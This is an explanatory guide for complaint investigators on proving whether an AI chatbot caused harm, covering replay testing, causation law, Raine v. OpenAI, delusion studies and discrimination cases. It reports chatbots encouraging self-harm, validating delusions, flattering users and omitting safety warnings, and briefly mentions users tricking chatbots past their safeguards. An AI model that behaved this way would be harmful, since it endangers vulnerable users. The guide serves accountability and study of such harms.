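With software that kept the order of the additions fixed, all 1,000 replies were identical. This software was slower: in a separate speed test with a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds to do what the normal software did in 26. According to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing models' cultural values, commercial services that run models for developers currently don't guarantee identical replies.

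The hardware can matter too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of processors could significantly alter a model's replies. This was especially true of models that reason before they answer, because a small early difference can change the rest of the reasoning. A model may therefore behave a little differently on a provider's test machine than on the servers its customers use.

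A model's answers vary more when the question changes slightly than when it is repeated exactly. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested two models with repeated prompts. At a temperature of zero, about 24 per cent of GPT-4o mini's outputs were distinct when the prompt stayed exactly the same, and 57 per cent when the researchers altered it slightly. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. An investigator should therefore paste in the complainant's exact words, including any spelling mistakes.

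Running the replay at a temperature of zero reduces the noise but could hide the fault. If the ibuprofen answer normally has a 3 per cent chance of beginning with a reassurance, at zero the software will begin with the warning practically every time, and the replay won't reproduce the fault. *GYROval* cites a case study of true-or-false questions in which lowering the temperature from one to zero raised the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4, so the effect isn't limited to rare replies.

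The best temperature setting is the one the product used on the day of the original conversation, but the investigator may not be able to choose it. The newest version of Anthropic's developer interface rejects requests that set the temperature, and *M-GATE* (2026), a paper on testing models in several languages, found that some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero.

Replies can be worded differently and still give the same answer. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between six and eleven versions of the code in each experiment, and every version was correct. Investigators replaying a conversation should therefore count how many replies were harmful and ignore differences in phrasing.

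### Running the replay

The provider will usually have to run the replay, because an outsider who uses the developer interface gets the model without the app's system prompt, memory or filters. The investigator should watch, in person or on a shared screen, and take a copy of every output. The procedure has five steps:

1. Restore the model version, system prompt, memory, settings and conversation history. Use saved copies of any web pages.
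2. Write down what will count as a harmful reply before anyone sees a new output.
3. Fix the number of runs in advance, complete them all and keep every result.
4. Shuffle the replies and give them to somebody who doesn't know which version or setting produced each one.
5. Repeat the test with one thing changed, such as an earlier or later version.

In the warfarin case, the investigator wants to know how often the chatbot leaves out the warning under the experimental system prompt, which discouraged "repetitive" warnings, and whether it leaves the warning out less often under the standard prompt.

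She first asks the engineer to display the text assembled for a trial run and compares it with the record from 9 June. The two don't match because the test account has no stored memories. The model would have received a question about ibuprofen from someone with no known medical conditions. The engineer adds the missing entry, "Takes warfarin." Without this check, the provider could have run a thousand replays of the wrong question without realizing it.

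A pharmacist helps her write the scoring rule. A reply is harmful if it tells the man he can take ibuprofen but neither warns him about bleeding nor tells him to ask a pharmacist or doctor first. They also settle borderline cases before reading the replies, because afterwards they might adjust the rule to suit the result they expected. A warning in the last line counts, but a general reminder that the chatbot can make mistakes does not.

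The provider runs the conversation 40 times with each system prompt. Fixing the number of runs beforehand prevents either side from stopping the test when the results favor it. The provider spreads the runs over several days because server load can affect the replies. The pharmacist then scores the 80 replies in shuffled order, without knowing which prompt produced each one.

Suppose six of the 40 replies under the experimental prompt are harmful, and none of the 40 under the standard prompt. If the prompt made no difference, and six of the 80 replies would have been harmful anyway, all six would be in the experimental group only about once in 80 times. That result is good evidence that the experimental prompt increased the risk. Whether the prompt caused this man's bleed also depends on what he did after reading the reply.

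In a second test, she could add a request for short answers or switch to the July version of the model. She should change one thing at a time, because if the version and the prompt both change, she won't know which made the difference.

### Reading the numbers

Six harmful replies in 40 runs is 15 per cent, but 40 runs is a small sample, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 30 per cent. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in at least 95 of every 100 such experiments. The investigator can report that the fault was repeatable, but she should not tell the provider that exactly 15 per cent of its users were at risk.

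A result with no harmful replies among the 40 is easier to misread, because the true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as about 7 per cent, the usual one-sided 95 per cent upper limit. At that rate, the provider would get 40 harmless replies in a row about one time in 20.

A test of 40 runs is likely to miss rarer faults. If a fault occurs in 1 per cent of runs, each run has a 99 per cent chance of being harmless, and the chance that all 40 are harmless is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67 per cent.

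| True rate of harmful replies | Chance of seeing one in a single run | In 40 runs | In 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4% | 26% |
| 1% | 1% | 33% | 95% |
| 3% | 3% | 70% | Over 99% |
| 15% | 15% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Forty runs are enough to find a common fault, but an investigator who wants to rule out a rate of 1 per cent or more needs about 300 runs with no harmful replies. For a short chat, the extra runs cost little. Scoring takes longer, but software could pick out the replies that don't mention bleeding, and the pharmacist could read those closely, along with a random sample of the rest.

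A rate of 1 per cent can still matter a great deal. If 50,000 people on blood thinners asked the same question, about 500 would get the harmful reply.

### When nobody can reproduce the reply

An authentic log proves that the chatbot gave the reply, while a replay can show only whether the reply was a rare event or a repeatable fault. If the provider's log contains the sentence about ibuprofen, 300 harmless replays do not cast doubt on it. They suggest that the man received a rare reply, or that the replays did not restore some important condition of the original conversation.

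Providers and journalists can easily confuse these two questions. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes parts of the complaint that became public in October. Those parts allege that in 2025 the company's chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves, and that one told a user worried about their weight to starve for a week or two. Oberoi tried the platform and couldn't reproduce any of these responses.

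Oberoi also reported that Character.AI had since added self-harm and crisis tools and stopped minors from having open-ended chats, so Oberoi tested a different product. The result is mildly encouraging about the platform in October 2026 but is almost no evidence about 2025. Even without the new safeguards, a few attempts could easily have missed the behaviour, because Oberoi had neither the original conversations nor the users' histories.

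Older records are much better evidence of what the chatbots wrote. According to the lawsuit, a user emailed the company's help centre in March 2025 to report a chatbot's aggression and quoted some of its replies. If the email is genuine, somebody complained when the company could still have looked up the conversation and re-run it on the same model version. A complaint body should ask whether the company did either.

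If a screenshot is the only evidence and a replay produces something similar, the complainant's account becomes more believable, because the replay shows that the model could have written the reply. It doesn't prove that the model gave him that reply. Similarly, the doctors who questioned ChatGPT 3.5 about bromide couldn't prove what it had told their patient.

### What defeats a replay

*Missing memory* can change the question, as it nearly did in the warfarin case, and may also affect the tone of a reply. OpenAI found that in some cases memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, so a test on a new account could have understated the problem. If the provider has lost the memory entries, the investigator can run the replay with and without the entries the complainant describes. If the harmful reply is equally common both ways, the gap in the record probably doesn't matter. If it appears only with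 a particular entry, the case depends on whether that entry existed.

*Changed web pages* can alter the result of a re-run if the chatbot searched the internet. A health site that gave it wrong information in June may have corrected the article by September. The provider should turn off live search and give the model the page text saved from the original conversation. If nobody kept a copy, a web archive may have one from around that date, but the investigator can't be sure that the chatbot received the same text.

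Long conversations are the hardest to re-run because the replay can diverge from the original. If the replay starts from the first message, the model may give a different second reply, and the user's next recorded message will then respond to something the model didn't write in the replay. By the tenth message, the exchange may make no sense. Investigators usually solve this by supplying the recorded conversation up to the disputed reply, including the chatbot's earlier messages, and regenerating only that reply.

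This tests the last step fairly but doesn't test anything that led up to it. In a case like the Raines', where the alleged harm built up over months, the chatbot's main fault may be a gradual drift towards more dangerous replies. The investigator could test several points in the conversation, such as the first mention of self-harm and the first reply that failed to suggest help, to see where the risk increased. She could also ask researchers to run whole conversations with a simulated user. Those would show how often the chatbot drifts with the simulated user, who may behave quite differently from a distressed teenager.

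If the provider can't or won't restore a retired model, the investigator can test the versions released just before and just after it. If both give the harmful reply, the missing version probably did too. If neither does, she has learned very little, because the fault may have been only in the missing version. When OpenAI withdrew the April update to GPT-4o, it restored the previous version, so testing the versions users had before and after the update would have missed the fault.

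## Deciding whether the AI caused the harm

A replay may show that a chatbot often gives dangerous advice, but the person who complained could have ignored that advice or come to harm for some other reason. An investigator can split causation into four links and test each against the evidence:

- The output was faulty.
- The person relied on it or was affected by it.
- The harm followed.
- The harm would probably not have happened otherwise.

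In the warfarin case, a pharmacist has already said the reply was unsafe. To find out whether the man relied on it, the investigator asks when he bought the ibuprofen and when he took the first tablet. A receipt from 10 June, the day after the chat, would support his account. The hospital notes show when the bleeding began, and a doctor can say whether a few days of ibuprofen could have caused it.

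For the last link in the causal chain, the investigator should compare what happened with what would have happened if the chatbot had given a safe answer, not with a world without chatbots, in which the complainant might have taken the ibuprofen without asking anybody. He will say that he would have heeded a warning, but most people would say that after a stomach bleed. His earlier behaviour is better evidence. If the chatbot advised him in March to avoid cranberry juice and he replied by asking what he could drink instead, he probably takes warnings seriously.

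### More likely than not

On the balance of probabilities, an investigator accepts that the AI caused the harm if they think this is more than 50 per cent likely, so a 49 per cent chance is not enough. This rule can be harsh, as in the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005). A doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment, and his chance of a cure fell from 42 to 25 per cent. The House of Lords refused him compensation because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment.

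Testing each link separately can also make a weak case look strong. If three links are independent and each is 70 per cent likely, the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. The links are seldom fully independent, because the same evidence often supports several of them. The investigator should still ask at the end whether the whole account is more likely than not.

Courts usually decide whether a fault caused harm by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the fault. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1968), a casualty doctor sent a vomiting night watchman home without examining him, and he died of arsenic poisoning. The doctor had been negligent, but the man's widow lost because treatment would probably not have saved him.

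This test works badly when several causes act together. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed lung disease after inhaling dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. He could not show that he would have stayed well without the dust from that source. The House of Lords still held the employer liable because that dust had made a *material contribution* to the disease, meaning a more than negligible one.

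The material contribution test suits an illness with many causes, but the complainant must still show that the alleged cause contributed at all. In *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023), a man blamed his Parkinson's disease on a solvent he had used at work. The Court of Appeal accepted that the *Bonnington* approach could apply to such a disease, but he lost because the evidence did not show that the solvent had contributed to it.

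An ombudsman with a "fair and reasonable" test normally asks similar questions but has more discretion when the answer is uncertain. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman can treat uncertainty about what would have happened as an injustice in itself. A patient in Mr Gregg's position might get a modest payment for never knowing whether prompt treatment would have cured him. The Financial Ombudsman Service has sometimes told a bank to refund only part of a scam loss because the customer had also been careless.

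This flexibility makes it easier to resolve a small claim without hiring experts. A court is better suited to deciding whether a chatbot caused a psychotic illness, because it can test the medical evidence by cross-examination. An ombudsman could still find that the chatbot's replies were unacceptable without deciding what caused the illness.

### A hotel bill and seven months of chats

Two invented cases show how much the difficulty varies.

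A woman has booked a £380 hotel room in York. Ten days before her stay, she tells the hotel's chatbot that her daughter is ill and asks how long she has to cancel. The chatbot says that cancellation is free until 48 hours before arrival, but the real limit is seven days. She replies that she will wait and see, cancels three days before arrival, and loses the £380.

A sound engineer in Bristol talks to a chatbot most nights for seven months. He comes to believe that old recordings contain hidden messages, and the chatbot calls his discovery historic. He stops sleeping, loses his job and spends three weeks in a psychiatric hospital. Doctors treated him for depression in his twenties, and his marriage ended shortly before the chats began.

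| Link | Hotel bill | Seven months of chats |
|---|---|---|
| The output was faulty | One sentence contradicts the hotel's policy | Thousands of replies, many of them harmless on their own |
| The person was affected | She said she would wait, and did | He may have brought the belief to the chatbot |
| The harm followed | £380 on a known date | The illness came on gradually |
| It would probably not have happened otherwise | She was ready to cancel in time | The divorce, lack of sleep or an earlier illness might have led to the same breakdown |

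Even the hotel case depends on whether a correct answer would have prevented the loss. If the woman had asked only five days before arrival, the correct answer would have come too late to save her the money.

In the engineer's case, the investigator should build a timeline from his chat log, medical records, employer's attendance records and messages to friends. She can use it to check who first raised each belief, how the chatbot responded when he had doubts, and whether he acted on its replies. If he improved during two weeks away from the chatbot, that would support his complaint, though he may have stopped using it because he already felt better.

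A psychiatrist would have to consider other possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose doctors attributed his manic episode to drugs. A chatbot had also appeared to reinforce his delusions and had contradicted medical advice. The chatbot could have made his condition worse without starting it.

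The investigator may find it easier to prove that the chatbot contributed to one consequence than that it caused the whole illness. If the chatbot urged the engineer to resign and drafted the letter, and he resigned an hour later, she might conclude that it contributed to the loss of his job, even if she can't say what caused his psychosis.

Some serious injuries have a shorter chain of causation. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a lawsuit by the parents of a woman who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures. In a case like this, an investigator could compare the schedule in the log with pharmacy records and the remaining tablets to see whether the patient followed it. Doctors would then have to say whether the lower dose probably led to the death.

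### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine's parents and OpenAI draw opposite conclusions about his death from the same chat history. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed in San Francisco on 26 August, makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. No court has decided what caused his death, so everything that follows about ChatGPT's role is an allegation or a defence.

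The family's lawyers allege in the Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) that ChatGPT validated and encouraged the 16-year-old's suicide plans and helped him with them. The family also cites hundreds of messages that OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged for self-harm. Those flags may show that the company could have recognised the danger, but they don't show what would have happened if it had acted.

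To prove that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, his family needs to say what OpenAI should have done differently. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. A court could therefore ask whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had ended those conversations.

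OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law, the company argued that the full history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. It said Adam had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) also reports OpenAI's claim that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI accused the family of quoting selected parts of the chats and gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

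The company's claim that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times could support either side. If he ignored all those messages, one more might have made no difference. But their failure might also have been a sign that the company needed to do something else, such as stop the conversation or alert a person. It also matters a great deal whether ChatGPT gave a crisis number and then encouraged him or gave the number and refused to continue.

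Earlier illness makes it harder to prove that he would otherwise have lived, but it doesn't rule out that the AI materially contributed to his death. A company may also owe more care to somebody it knows is vulnerable. In England, suicide does not automatically break the chain of causation. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a man became severely depressed after a factory accident and died by suicide almost six years later. The House of Lords held his employer liable for the death because the accident had caused the depression. The Raines' case will depend on California law, which may treat the question differently.

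*Raine* is now one of many coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge. The Superior Court of California (2026) order lists *Raine* among them. After a July hearing, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that the litigation could last for years. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). These cases are separate from the suits by eight state attorneys general described in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

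### Studies of people who report harm

Research on other users can help an investigator judge whether a chatbot can contribute to an illness like the engineer's. Most of this research is about delusions.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people reportedly harmed psychologically by using chatbots. The researchers defined 28 kinds of behaviour, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and used an AI model to label every message. They checked 560 of the labels, and 77.9 per cent matched the majority view of human raters.

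Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of theirs. The researchers verified 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent.

These logs are good evidence that chatbots sometimes respond dangerously to vulnerable people, but much weaker evidence of what those responses cause. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group, so they could not tell how many people had received similar replies without coming to harm.

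In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the chatbot's influence from the user's, apparently using logs from the same 19 people. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, and found that the chatbot's earlier messages and the user's own history together predicted the user's next message much better than the user's history alone.

In the researchers' model, a user's delusional message had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest average effect, roughly tripling the odds that it would later endorse a delusion. So the engineer might have introduced the idea of hidden messages, and the chatbot might then have kept returning to it.

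But prediction doesn't prove causation. If lack of sleep was making the engineer steadily more unwell, he might have responded more and more eagerly to the chatbot's claims and then repeated them, even if he would have become just as ill without the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out such hidden causes. An experiment could rule them out, but deliberately encouraging someone's delusions would be unethical.

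*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 written accounts instead of logs. Of these, 95 came from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others who knew them. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Four accounts described a death by suicide. Nobody verified the accounts, and the researchers say the accounts don't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots cause it.

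The people who knew the users were much more likely than the users themselves to mention isolation and loss of insight. They might have noticed problems the users couldn't see, or they might have reported more severe cases. An investigator should therefore also speak to someone close to the complainant, if the complainant agrees.

These three studies do not independently confirm one another, because they all drew on the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them. Hospital records provide a different kind of sample. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at a medical centre in Tennessee and identified 28 whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18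 cases, and to have triggered new symptoms in someone previously healthy in only three.

That pattern fits material contribution better than the idea that a chatbot makes healthy people ill. But staff may not have asked every patient about chatbots, and 17 of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, so it is hard to know how their illness would have developed without a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review of patients' chatbot use, concludes that existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

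An investigator can still use the studies to decide what to look for in a long log. *DelusionEval* (2026), which tests models on real users' conversation histories, could help her judge whether the chatbot's replies were unusually bad. Moore and colleagues have published their labelling tool but recommend it only for broad statistics or for selecting messages for a person to read.

### From a group's risk to one person's

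When researchers know how much an exposure raises the risk of an illness, they can estimate the probability that the exposure caused a particular case. The formula is (RR − 1)/RR, where RR, the relative risk, is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4 in every 1,000 people on warfarin have a stomach bleed over a certain period, compared with 12 in 1,000 among similar people who also take ibuprofen. The relative risk is 12/4, or 3, and the probability of causation is (3 − 1)/3, or 67 per cent. Of the 12 people who bled, about four would have bled anyway, so the ibuprofen accounts for the other eight.

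The result passes 50 per cent only when the relative risk is above 2. In *XYZ v Schering Health Care* (2002), women who had developed blood clots sued the makers of certain contraceptive pills. The English judge put the relative risk, compared with older pills, at about 1.7. That gives a probability of 41 per cent, and the claims failed.

The formula can mislead when a person differs from the average patient, as the man on warfarin may. If he had an old ulcer, his risk without ibuprofen might be 40 in 1,000. If ibuprofen adds eight cases per 1,000 whatever the starting risk, the probability that it caused his bleed falls to 8/48, or 17 per cent. If it triples everyone's risk, the probability stays at 67 per cent. The average figures don't show whether ibuprofen adds a fixed amount to the risk or multiplies it.

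The formula can also give too low an answer. Without the ibuprofen, some of the four people who would have bled anyway might have bled months later than they did. The ibuprofen would then have caused more than eight of the 12 bleeds, but the formula would count only eight.

The risk figures must also reflect cause and effect. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found that the odds of at least moderate depression were 30 per cent higher among daily users of generative AI. If an investigator treated this as a relative risk of 1.3, she would get a 23 per cent probability that AI use caused a daily user's depression. But the calculation would be meaningless if the odds were higher only because depressed people turn to chatbots more often, and the survey can't rule that out.

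Medical research can supply figures for the last step in the warfarin case because a drug caused the bleeding. The engineer's exposure was the conversation itself, and nobody has reliable figures comparing the risk of psychosis in people who have such conversations with the risk in similar people who don't. The 28 patients in Tennessee are counted as a share of mental health patients, which doesn't provide that comparison.

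Providers may be able to produce better figures. If a provider randomly gave some users a more flattering version of a model, it could compare how often signs of a crisis appeared in each group's chats. Random assignment would make the groups similar in other respects, though not every hospital admission or death would show up in the chats.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and makes it easier to prove that a product caused an injury. A claimant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products put on the market after that date.

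The man's June chat is therefore too early for the directive to cover, even if he lived in Cork. The directive could later cover a chatbot launched before the deadline, because a substantial update can count as placing a new product on the market.

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for work. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so the engineer's illness could qualify. The directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, such as the hotel bill and the Lisbon tickets. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made some other claims about AI easier to prove.

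A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must make certain presumptions:

| What the court finds | What it presumes |
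|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
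| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The product was defective, the defect caused the damage, or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one may add little in countries such as Ireland, where claimants only have to show that something is more likely than not. It should help more in countries whose courts normally require more certainty.

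A provider could also argue that a bad answer is information, not a defective product. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product. Under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper in *Krone* (2021). A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

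The ibuprofen reply resembles a columnist's advice in a newspaper, but a newspaper only publishes the advice, whereas a chatbot's software generates the answer. If a system prompt discouraged warnings, a claimant could argue that the software's design was defective. That seems the better argument, but courts have not settled the question.

A complaint body could adopt parts of this approach without waiting for the courts. It could require the complainant to make a plausible case, then expect the provider to produce its records. If it found that a reply was unsafe because it lacked a warning, and that the injury was of the kind the warning should have prevented, it could presume that the reply caused the injury unless the provider showed otherwise. A stomach bleed after unsafe advice about ibuprofen would meet that test. Psychosis after months of flattering replies might not, because researchers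 don't yet know how often such replies lead to psychosis.

The body should publish any such presumption before using it, so that companies know what they have to rebut. Equality law already shifts the burden of proof in some discrimination cases.

### The user's own conduct

OpenAI argues in *Raine* that Adam broke its rules against using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. PC Gamer quoted the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, who called the company's response "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to find fault with everyone else, including Adam.

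If a user broke the company's terms, the investigator should still ask whether the company could have foreseen the misuse, what it did to prevent it, and whether the misuse contributed to the harm, because the breach does not by itself show what caused the injury. A company that scans messages for signs of self-harm expects some users to discuss it. The EU directive also takes account of reasonably foreseeable use, which can include the predictable behaviour of children and misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. A company cannot use its terms to exclude liability under the directive.

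A misuse defence is stronger when an adult has repeatedly and deliberately deceived the chatbot to get round its safeguards, because no company can make a product safe against every determined user. Investigators should be able to see from the log how much effort the user needed. A safeguard was weak if one vague remark about writing a novel was enough to turn it off.

A more common problem is that the user ignored other advice. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* describes a lawsuit by David Rosenthal, who says he was hospitalised with mental health problems soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. He alleges that it helped him choose medicines, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. A provider could reply that the user made that decision himself, but this would be less convincing if its chatbot had encouraged him.

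A complainant's carelessness often reduces compensation without defeating the claim. The EU directive allows this, and English courts can reduce damages by whatever share they consider just. Suppose the man's warfarin came with a leaflet warning against ibuprofen. If he had read it that morning and taken the ibuprofen anyway, the chatbot's reply might have made little difference. If he had last seen it two years earlier, he could reasonably say he asked the chatbot because he wasn't sure, and an ombudsman might make only a small reduction or none.

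## Investigating a complaint of discrimination

A complainant normally has to prove what caused the harm. Equality law relaxes this rule for discrimination, because usually only the person or company that made a decision knows why. The woman with the Nigerian surname knows that the letting agency's chatbot offered her colleague three viewings and her none, but she can't see the property list, the system prompt or the replies other people received.

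### How the burden of proof shifts

In the EU and Britain, a person who accuses an agency of discrimination first has to establish facts that suggest it. If they do, the agency loses unless it proves that it did not discriminate. Lawyers call the first step making a *prima facie* case and say that it shifts the burden of proof to the agency.

She needs more than a feeling that the agency wronged her, but much less than proof. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination complaints, gives an example in its 2023 evaluation of Dutch equality law (published on the government site Officiële Bekendmakingen). A bicycle repairer refused to lend a bike to a black woman for no clear reason. He later gave inconsistent explanations and would not say what his conditions for lending were. The Institute held that this was enough to raise a presumption of discrimination.

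*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), a paper on EU law and AI, explains that a respondent's refusal to provide relevant information can itself support a *prima facie* case, so it can also help to shift the burden of proof. In *Meister* (2012), a German company had twice rejected a Russian-born engineer without an interview, although it accepted that she was qualified. The EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to see the successful applicant's file, but that a court could take the company's complete refusal of information into account.

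The two replies from the letting agency's chatbot are weak evidence by themselves, but if the agency also refused to show which flats were available that afternoon, the woman's case would be much stronger.

But many people never complain. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) points out that discrimination by an algorithm is largely invisible to its victims, who may notice hostility in a person but not in software. The woman found out only because a colleague sent the same message.

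### Direct and indirect discrimination

*Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse than another person in a similar situation because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin. The agency would discriminate directly if its chatbot hid flats from people with Nigerian surnames, whether or not anyone at the agency intended it. The law allows few excuses for direct racial discrimination.

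*Indirect discrimination* occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Suppose the chatbot offers viewings only to people with three years of British rental history. Recent immigrants would lose out more often than other applicants. The agency could defend the rule by showing that it was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as making sure tenants can pay. If checking a recent payslip would achieve that aim equally well, the defence would probably fail.

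Software complicates the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination because it can use one piece of information as a stand-in for another. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) proposes two tests for deciding when this amounts to direct discrimination. The first is whether the information is close enough to the protected characteristic to act as a proxy for it, and the second is whether the system actually used it. A surname may pass the first test. To apply the second, an investigator has to change the surname and see whether the model's replies change.

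The Institute had to distinguish direct from indirect discrimination in 2023, when Breeze, a Dutch dating app, asked for a ruling on its own matching algorithm. According to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024), the Institute found no direct discrimination. But it accepted Breeze's assumptions and concluded that the algorithm showed the profiles of non-white users less often, which was indirect discrimination. It did not decide whether Breeze could justify this.

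American lawyers call indirect discrimination *disparate impact*. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) explains that victims can challenge a harmful system without proving that its creators meant to discriminate. But Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) report that the Trump administration has expressed hostility to this approach, so a complainant in Chicago may get less help from federal agencies than the law suggests.

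### Robin Pocornie's exams

The best-documented investigation of alleged discrimination by software concerns Robin Pocornie, a master's student in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam in 2020/21. Most exams had moved online because of the pandemic, and the university used Proctorio, a program meant to prevent cheating. Before a student could see the questions, the program used the webcam to check that somebody was there.

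Pocornie, who is black, said she often got the message "face not found" or "room too dark". Several times the program shut her out during an exam and she had to log in again. DutchNews.nl (2023) reported that the program worked when she shone a lamp directly on her face. She suspected that her skin colour was the reason for the problems.

The Proctorio case is useful to an investigator because it shows how the Institute handled the evidence. Proctorio used face detection, which looks for a face in an image without identifying the person. It was not a general-purpose model, so the case offers no evidence of how chatbots treat people.

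The Institute published an interim ruling in December 2022. Its press release, translated in PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), explains why the burden of proof shifted. Both sides agreed that the software had caused Pocornie trouble on several occasions, and academic research had found that face detection generally works less well on people with darker skin. That research did not cover her own exams, but she had had no effective opportunity to examine the software, and EU case law allows a person in that position to rely on more general data.

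The university had already offered two pieces of evidence. Proctorio had told it that an outside study found no sign of discrimination, but the study was secret, so nobody could check it. The university had also reviewed its log data and said that Pocornie had not had exceptional trouble. The Institute considered this data incomplete because it did not sufficiently compare her experience with that of other students, and gave the university ten weeks to provide better evidence.

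The comparison that had been missing decided the final ruling in October 2023. The university submitted an analysis of login data that it said showed Pocornie had not had significantly more problems than other students taking the same exam. In one exam she had taken longer to get through the checks and had needed to restart. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) quotes the Institute's finding that this was due to other things, "such as a poor internet connection or wearing glasses". The university, as respondent, had therefore supplied both the decisive records and the analysis of them.

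The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom objected in its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) that one of the university's own professors had written the statistical report. Bits of Freedom had analysed the report at the request of the Racism and Technology Center, which supported Pocornie, and argued that it did not prove the software was fair. The group also criticised the Institute for examining only her case and not how the software worked in general.

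In *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies*, Jansen Reventlow (2023) accused the Institute of taking a technology company's word over a black woman's experience. She cited research by the broadcaster RTL Nieuws which found that Proctorio could not properly recognise black faces. Proctorio maintains that its auditors "found no measurable bias", and says critics have relied on tests with an unsuitable set of photographs.

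The Institute was right that a general weakness in the software could not establish what had happened in Pocornie's exams. But login data can miss part of the harm. If a student gets through the checks in a normal time because she is shining a lamp on her face, her record looks like everyone else's. An investigator with the same complaint today should ask the student to repeat the check on the same computer with and without the lamp, and with and without her glasses. The investigator should also ask for the results of other dark-skinned students, since a comparison with the whole class could hide a problem that those students shared.

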